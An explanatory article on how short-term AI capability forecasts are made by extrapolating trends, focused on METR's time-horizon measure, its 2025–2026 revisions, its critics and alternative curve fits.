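# Short-term forecasts of AI capability and their use in public warnings

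## How a short-term AI forecast is drawn from a trend

Short-term forecasts of AI capability are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do within the next few years. Most of the influential ones are extrapolations. Researchers measure how fast AI models have improved over a recent period, assume that pace will continue, and calculate when the models will reach a level that matters. Campaign groups cite these forecasts when they argue that governments must act soon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit a single trend chart with helping to set off advocacy for a slowdown in AI development, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

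That chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. The best-known earlier trend of this kind is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the density of components on a computer chip kept doubling at a regular pace and predicted that it would go on doubling. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the pattern held for more than 50 years. AI forecasters work with a much shorter record, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that they plot a statistical estimate instead of a physical quantity.

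### From a measure to a date

A forecaster first chooses a measure of AI capability. One option is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI models. A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend, because models soon saturate it, meaning they solve so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US research organization RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

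Forecasters therefore prefer measures that apply across several generations of models. METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model estimated from results on many benchmarks. The ECI covers more kinds of test, while a time horizon has a unit that a lay reader can understand. Both depend heavily on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly and automatically, such as writing code that must pass tests.

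Forecasters then choose which models to plot, usually only frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. They plot each one by its release date and fit a curve to the points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the chart, did this with 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. It found that the 50% time horizon had grown exponentially, with a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months.

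The last step is to choose a threshold and extend the curve until it crosses it. The date of the crossing is the forecast. Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, a month of full-time work, partly because new employees begin to produce economic value after roughly that long. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses four thresholds: a workday of 8 hours, a workweek of 40, a workmonth of 167 and a workyear of 2,000. The paper, however, calls its dates an extrapolation that depends on the trend continuing, rather than a forecast that AI agents will replace software products.

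### The arithmetic of doublings

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. A time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every seven months reaches two hours after seven months, four hours after 14 months, and 32 hours after 35 months. On an ordinary scale, the curve looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling has the same height, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from 16 to 32. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, and the slope of the line is the rate of growth.

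In symbols, let h₀ be the present level, D the doubling time and t the time from now:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D), and therefore log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/D

Putting the threshold in place of h(t) and solving for t gives the formula behind most of these forecasts:

**time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)**

The number of doublings needed to get from the present level to the threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the present level. Going from one hour to 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. The table multiplies that number by each of three doubling times. Its last column shows how much the date changes if the starting level is wrong by a factor of ten, which equals 3.3 doublings at any starting level.

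| Doubling time | Wait from 1 hour to 167 hours | Shift in the date from a tenfold error in the level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 months | 23 months |
| 4 months | 30 months | 13 months |
| 3.6 months | 27 months | 12 months |

Kwa and colleagues measured a long-run doubling time of seven months. The two shorter values also have some support in their data. When the researchers included only models released in 2024, they got a doubling time of 143 days in one analysis and about three months in another.

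In a long-range forecast, an error in the trend's slope shifts the date far more than an error in its level, so forecasters worry less about a tenfold error in level than an outsider might expect. Kwa and colleagues use the example of OpenAI's model o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, the trend reaches a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's measured horizon adds 0.6 years to the wait, and by the same calculation, cutting it tenfold adds about two years. Doubling the doubling time adds 4.8 years.

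The time horizon measured for a model can be ten times longer at a 50% success rate than at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's results for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A forecast based on the 80% figure starts 3.4 doublings lower and, if the horizon doubles every seven months, reaches the same threshold two years later. The gap was smaller for earlier models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) put it at two doublings, or 14 months.

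This arithmetic is reassuring only if the error is a constant factor, the same for old models and new ones, so that it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows from one model to the next makes the slope wrong. Critics of the time horizon sometimes allege this kind of error. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, for example, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between projected horizons and real work inside AI companies has been widening month by month.

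### Level, rate, shape and meaning

Any date obtained this way is subject to uncertainty about the measurement of the present level, the fitted rate, the shape of the curve, and what crossing the threshold would mean for the world. Published error bars seldom cover more than two of these four uncertainties. *The Customer Is the Builder* states that its bands reflect only which models entered the fit, so they leave out uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

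A forecast starts from the newest models, whose horizons are often the hardest to measure. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and the newest models fail few of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is thirteen times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or more than two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. Lee concludes that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

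If METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for AI models, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope of the trend will be less affected, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on the chart. METR also had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential. But their result means that forecasters who count doublings are treating different amounts of progress as equal.

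Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, so 7.4 doublings could take between 40 and 58 months. The choice of period matters as much as the statistics, since a trend fitted to the last two years of models can be far steeper than one fitted to the last six, and a forecaster has to decide which of them describes the present. Estimates of very recent changes are even less certain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Applied to a 52-month wait, that range would shorten it to between 17 and 40 months.

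The forecast also depends on the shape of the trend. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale is correct only if the doubling time stays constant, and it may not. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises ever faster until an inflection point, then slows and levels off. On a logarithmic scale it starts as a straight line and bends downwards. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the line bends upwards. Exponential, sigmoid and superexponential growth look alike for a long time. The table below gives invented figures for one curve of each kind, all starting at one hour and first doubling in about seven months. The sigmoid has a ceiling of 100 hours, and each superexponential doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

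| Months from start | Exponential | Sigmoid | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 21 | 8 hours | 7.5 hours | 10 hours |
| 28 | 16 hours | 14 hours | 29 hours |
| 35 | 32 hours | 24 hours | 96 hours |
| 42 | 64 hours | 39 hours | 415 hours |

After 21 months, the highest of the three forecasts is only 1.4 times the lowest, a difference well within the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. But the exponential reaches 167 hours in 52 months and the superexponential in 38, while the sigmoid never reaches it. Kwa and colleagues kept to the exponential because it fitted their 12 models very closely with only two parameters, and they judged that a more elaborate curve would be more likely to fit noise than to improve the prediction. They add that without any sign of levelling off in the data, it is essentially impossible to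 say whether or when a plateau will come.

Arguments about the trend's shape therefore depend on what might cause it to change. Limits on computing power could slow it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems, could steepen it. Kwa and colleagues thought it likely that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. In the superexponential example, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. An AI that could do any task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon by definition, although it need not be arbitrarily capable.

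The last uncertainty is whether test results carry over to real work. It would remain even if the curve were known perfectly, because the curve only predicts when a system will reach a given score on a test. Kwa and colleagues trace most of their uncertainty to this question and to future changes in the trend, and their error bars include neither. Lee points out that real tasks often connect to other tasks, involve other people and lack an agreed test of success. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a chart of 50% success on software tasks has no bearing on reliability or general intelligence.

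Public warnings, however, tend to concern AGI or superintelligence rather than software. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work that people do, though definitions differ. Sarma and colleagues define it as AI that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level across many domains. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. No finite value on METR's chart corresponds to either. The wording of the target can change a forecast date by more than any of the quantities above. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to build scenarios to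 prepare for, rather than plan around a single date.

### Why a few years and not decades

The long record of other technologies offers a partial test of whether such trends can be trusted. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) assembled cost histories for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. For each past date, they estimated the rate of improvement from the five preceding annual changes, extended it forward, and compared the result with what happened. This produced 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead.

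Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost moves by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks stay in the series instead of washing out. A forecast can then fail in two ways, because new shocks accumulate and because the forecaster got the average rate wrong to begin with. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

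τ + τ²/m

where the first term comes from the shocks and the second from the misjudged rate. With five years of data the sum is 2.8 for a forecast two years ahead and 100 for one of twenty years. The typical error, its square root, is thus about six times as large on the logarithmic scale. The actual errors grew with distance much as the formula implies, although their overall size was larger than the simplest version of the model allows, since a good or bad year tended to affect the next.

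The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point the term for the misjudged rate is larger, and it grows with the square of the forecast's length. A five-year projection from METR's six-year record stays just short of that point, but one based on only two years of recent models goes well past it. Farmer and Lafond also found that errors shrank as they used longer histories. This pattern broadly held up to 35 years of data, although only five technologies had records that long. These results favor the slower long-run line, unless there is good independent reason to think the underlying process has changed.

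Extrapolations up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. Over longer periods, progress tended to be slightly slower than extrapolated, though few of the histories were long enough to test this. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

Using a different method of extrapolation does not offer much protection against error either. The main alternative to Moore's law is Wright's law, which ties falling cost to cumulative production instead of to time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared such rules and found that these two performed roughly equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when one of them misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount, so two extrapolations that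 agree may both be wrong.

The record applies only partly to AI. It concerns costs, which are easier to define than capabilities, and it covers only technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Among the remaining 53, the faster a technology improved, the more erratic its progress was. The fastest, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about every ten months, which is slower than METR's seven-month doubling. If the same pattern holds for AI, its forecasts should have wider margins of error than those for solar panels or transistors. AI forecasters have had little chance to learn how wide those margins should be because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, few of their forecasts have reached their target dates.

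## METR's measure of task length and its projection

Before 2025, forecasters had no single scale for comparing GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do little more than continue a text, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write and run programs by early 2025. Benchmarks saturated too soon to cover both models, and benchmark designers had often picked questions because the models of the time got them wrong. Kwa and colleagues wanted a unit that fits both easy and hard tasks, so they chose the time a person needs to complete a task.

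METR's statistics come from item response theory, a method for scoring examinations that uses the answers to estimate both how able each candidate is and how hard each question is. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people, so it only has to estimate the model's ability. This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* mentions exceptions in both directions, such as simple spatial puzzles that models fail and work that models do quickly but would take a person extremely long. The match is much better across METR's software tasks, where Kwa and colleagues found that human time, on a logarithmic scale, accounts for about four fifths of the variation in how often models succeed.

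### Tasks, human timings and model runs

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 that take a person one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering tasks of eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues created the other 66, which are single steps of a developer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds, so that they could also measure models from before 2023.

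One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a programmer three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A computer scores every task.

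METR then timed people on the same tasks. The testers were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They knew the field but not the particular task. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. METR excluded failed attempts from this calculation, though only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. METR had no human timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated those lengths.

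Each AI model runs as an agent in a program that lets it use tools such as a command line, and it attempts every task about eight times. METR records each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, an attempt counts as a success only if it reaches the level of a competent person. Many tasks are variations on one another, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

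### One model's horizon at 50% and 80%

The next step reduces all of a model's successes and failures to two numbers. Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. Fitting finds the h and β that best match the recorded successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

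With natural logarithms, the formula has a simpler equivalent. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (h/t)^β. Take an invented model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 60 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
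| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. A flatter curve widens the gap. With a β of 0.6 and the same 60-minute horizon at 50%, the 80% horizon is six minutes. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.5's horizons in the previous section, 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, differ by a factor of almost 11, which implies a β just under 0.6.

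Because two numbers describe the whole curve, results on long tasks affect the estimate for short ones. Suppose the invented model improves only on long tasks, and the new fit gives a horizon of 120 minutes with a β of 0.6. Its 80% horizon falls from 15 minutes to 12, even though it has not become worse at any task. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models while its 50% horizon was a record. A flatter fitted curve can produce this pattern even if the model has improved on short tasks.

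### The first trend and the month-long task

Kwa and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in February 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. That is 11.7 doublings in 74 months, or one about every 192 days. The fit to all 12 frontier models gave a longer doubling time of 207 days, because o3 lies well above the line. The 80% horizons were much shorter but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

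METR also compared failed runs by an older model, GPT-4, and a newer one, OpenAI's o1. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 repeated an action that had not worked. o1 did so in only 2 of 32, though it was failing at harder tasks, and it gave up too early in half of its failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's announcement of the result, offers the explanation that agents struggle more with stringing steps together than with any single step. It also acknowledges that the models of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's.

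Extending the trend line to 167 working hours gave a central date of mid-2029 for AI with a one-month horizon. The 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the paper's introduction puts the end a year later. A line fitted only to models from 2024 and 2025 moved the central date to 2027, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in it because it used only seven frontier models.

The abstract projects that if the results carry over to real software work and the trend continues, AI systems will within five years be able to automate many software tasks that now take people a month. The paper distinguishes this from "1-month AGI", a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month to do a task of any kind. METR measured only software and research tasks, and the horizon it projected was the length of task that AI systems complete with 50% success.

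Kwa and colleagues then tested the condition about real work in several ways. One test used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to public software projects. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the human time estimates caused the difference. The benchmark estimates how long each repair would take engineers who already know the code, and these estimates were especially low for the easiest repairs. Weak models, which solve only easy repairs, therefore got horizons that were too short, which made growth look too fast.

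### Revisions from January to May 2026

In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite with a larger one, which it called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and ended up with 228. Tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an evaluation program from the UK AI Security Institute, which made little difference to the results. It measured 14 of its 33 models again, with these 50% horizons in minutes and 95% intervals in brackets:

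| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The longer tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper end fell from 4.4 times the central value to 2.3 times. Most of the new values lie inside the old intervals. But the old models moved down and the new ones up, so the line became steeper:

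| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR had not retested the models from before 2023 and used their old values in both columns. Both sets contain largely the same models, so the faster recent pace came largely from the choice of tasks. METR explains that the added tasks probably have a somewhat different distribution of difficulty, and that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The change is small compared with the difference between fitting from 2019 and from 2024, but with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165, a threshold seven doublings away would still arrive about eight months sooner.

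Readers outside METR paid more attention to the recent pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new release, estimated that task length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers had been quickly raising their spending on this training from a low base. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than other computing use.

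METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. If those estimates were double the true times, the strongest models' time horizons could be overstated by up to one doubling. An error of one full doubling would matter little over the 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, but it would account for about 15% of the 6.5 doublings measured since the first GPT-4.

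METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the new suite as nearly saturated and mentioned the correction of a modelling error. The correction lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%, according to its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 14.5 hours in February to about 12 in April. A 20% cut equals a third of a doubling and delays a projected date by one to two months, far less than the uncertainty already attached to the Opus 4.6 estimate. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, wrote of that estimate, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

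In May 2026 METR published a time-horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports it as roughly 16 hours, with METR's caution that measurements at that level remain noisy. They are noisy because the tasks then cover only the upper part of the logistic curve, so a few long tasks determine where it crosses 50%. A model with a 16-hour horizon and a β of 1 still succeeds in 35% of attempts at a 30-hour task, the longest in the original suite. METR leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend fits, and *The Customer Is the Builder* follows the same rule in its own projection.

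### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new results as evidence on how far public models can speed up AI research. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Two weeks earlier, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looks at the pace of research inside that company.

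The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results as reported by The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That pace matches the tenfold annual growth in the January forum post, so the slowdown the post expected had not yet appeared.

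Several news accounts of the update say that the original chart showed a doubling every 4 months, but the paper's figure was 7. The error makes the trend look steady, although the pace nearly doubled as the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6. Part of that difference comes from the period used in the fit, since models released from 2024 onwards already had a doubling time of 3.6 months on the original suite.

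The 2025 projection can now be compared with a measurement. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling time of 207 days gives about ten hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The measured horizon of a working week, or 40 hours, is two doublings longer. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, would take another 2.1 doublings, which is about seven months at the recent pace and 14 at the 207-day pace. Either pace would put the one-month horizon in 2027, before the start of the paper's 80% interval and close to the date from the short trend that its authors distrusted.

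This comparison assumes that 40 hours in the new suite means the same as 40 hours in the old one, and the January revision showed that changing the tasks can alter the trend. Human timings are also harder to get at this length, since each attempt at a 40-hour task takes a professional a full week. If the estimate is too high by a factor of two, the one-month horizon would arrive 3.6 months later at the recent pace, which is still in 2027.

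The same update contains much weaker results on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an article in MIT Technology Review that describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

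MIT Technology Review's explanation again involves reinforcement learning. A developer can automatically reward a model for a program that passes its tests or for a correct answer in mathematics. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward, because nobody can check it quickly and people may disagree about what counts as good. On this account, the time horizon has been rising fastest in the kind of work that developers can most easily train for, which is also the kind METR can most easily score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised by the models' failures, and said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

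These results show a gap but do not yet show whether it is closing. Estimating a growth rate requires comparable scores from several generations of models, and the judgement tasks are new. The results still matter for forecasts that use the time horizon to predict automated AI research, because researchers have to choose what to test and recognise good arguments.

### Objections to the tasks and the timings

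In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart has almost nothing to do with whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. His main evidence comes from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every METR task, which rules out work whose quality is a matter of opinion. The tasks involve no other agents to negotiate or compete with. Few require the model to economise on a scarce resource, and few carry a severe penalty for a mistake.

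Kwa and colleagues had tried to measure the effect of such differences. They scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether a task is novel, limits resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin points out that no model succeeded in more than 30% of attempts on the messier half, and thinks METR should have made this its main result. METR replies that success rose over time at a similar pace in both halves, and that the messier half showed no sign of a plateau.

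Witkin's observation about the level of performance and METR's about its rate of growth can both be right. If performance on messy work lags by a constant factor, models will reach the same thresholds there later, and the doubling formula gives the delay in months. But METR's comparison is weaker evidence about the messiest real work, because even the messier half of its suite consists of tasks that a computer can score. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, says that testing messier work is difficult in practice because anything a computer can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overstating the models' abilities, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do.

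Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample of its peers. Choosing different people does change the result. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates matched the contractors' times and were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled newcomer an hour, and someone who knows the code might need only a few minutes.

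Timing top engineers at an AI company instead of METR's testers would shorten the measured horizons, because those engineers would be faster. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task is long would lengthen the horizons, and using the ordinary average would lengthen them by about 25%. Kwa thinks consistency matters more than any of these choices, because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the growth rate. In METR's sensitivity analysis, random errors in the human times had little effect on the projected date. Kwa accepts the economist Tom Cunningham's narrower criticism that most of the longest tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error there could make the acceleration of 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

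Developers can also train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* looks at the range between 1.5 and 3.5 hours in HCAST, which had few tasks and would largely determine the horizons of the best models of 2025. Most of these tasks were machine-learning tasks or cybersecurity contests to find a hidden piece of text. HCAST's documentation describes each task, so a developer could buy or generate similar exercises to raise its score. OpenAI and Anthropic have a motive to do this, since The Indian Express reports that they have competed for the longest horizon. Such training would affect only new models, which would make the trend too steep. The post shows how this could happen but does not show that it did. METR's larger suites make it harder for a handful of tasks to determine a result, although companies have strong commercial reasons to train on programming regardless of the test.

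### Reliability and the limit to software

Marcus criticized the reaction to Mythos Preview in May 2026. Some commentators, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, worried that the model had "broken" the chart by solving nearly every task in the suite. Marcus answered that it had done so only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. He considers reliability the central weakness of generative AI, and METR has no data at 95% or 99%. He also suspects that much of the recent progress came from added tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code, rather than from larger models. If so, spending more on scale would not necessarily continue the trend.

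The 2025 paper supports Marcus on the level of the 80% horizon but not on its trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Kwa concedes further that even the 80% horizons are "kind of fake", because a two-parameter curve cannot describe easy and hard tasks separately. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task length, more than METR had in its entire suite in January 2026. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

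How much this gap matters depends on the task. If a person or a program can easily check the result, a model that succeeds half the time may still save work, because the user can discard the failures. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because a failure has serious consequences or is hard to detect. The 50% horizon is almost no help in deciding whether to automate such tasks.

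Marcus also objects that the chart covers only software. He doubts that Mythos Preview could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. METR's follow-up work in other fields supports his general point. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to see and operate a computer screen. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons on these tasks grow at the same rate as in software, they lag by three to four years at the original pace, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling. The lag would be longer still for physical work. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

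### What the horizon does not mean

METR's staff have worked hard to correct enthusiastic readings of the chart. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx as saying that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. Kwa published a list of such misreadings nine months after the paper.

A model with a five-hour time horizon usually finishes the tasks it succeeds at in much less than five hours, though the horizon is most commonly misread as how long the model can work alone. The model also fails at some tasks shorter than five hours, so a manager can't hand over all of them. Small differences between models' horizons mean little because the estimates are so uncertain. METR at the time put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

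In some collections of tasks, even within software, the time a task takes humans does not predict whether a model will succeed at it. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours of work it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and models' success rates, and Kwa said he did not know why.

Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. A better model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take a person longer to fix. Kwa says METR would need detailed records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking output and doing the work themselves to turn horizons into an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Naam finds far shorter horizons in internal task records from OpenAI and Google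 than in METR's chart.

Kwa still defended the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the projection of a one-month horizon around 2030. But by his own count, horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

Kwa was more doubtful about horizons of months or years. Every task in METR's suite at the time was self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require them to work with others. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager for three years, or it might be able to do the whole job unsupervised. He thought METR's data could not show which, because none of the tasks included a conversation with a person.

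## Different curves fitted to METR's data

METR's projection of a month-long horizon assumes exponential growth. During 2026, several statisticians and independent analysts fitted other curves to METR's published results. Some of these curves level off within a year or two and others keep getting steeper, but most match the measurements about as well as the exponential does.

### A sigmoid with its inflection point in June 2025

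Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that growth may soon level off. The three University of Pennsylvania researchers took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid:

h(d) = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and the date of its inflection point. In the best fit, the inflection point falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid, but its inflection point was far in the future.

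A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the date of that point gives a rough idea of where this curve levels off. On the original suite, METR measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August. The fitted curve passes close to both, so its ceiling must be about twice those measurements, between 3 and 4.6 hours.

The two teams disagree partly because they measured error differently. Kwa and colleagues minimised the squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. On that scale, giving GPT-2 a horizon of five minutes instead of two seconds adds no more error than giving GPT-5 a horizon of 143 minutes instead of 138. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on models released since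 2024. Plotted in minutes, their horizons rise in a fairly straight line, as does the middle of a sigmoid.

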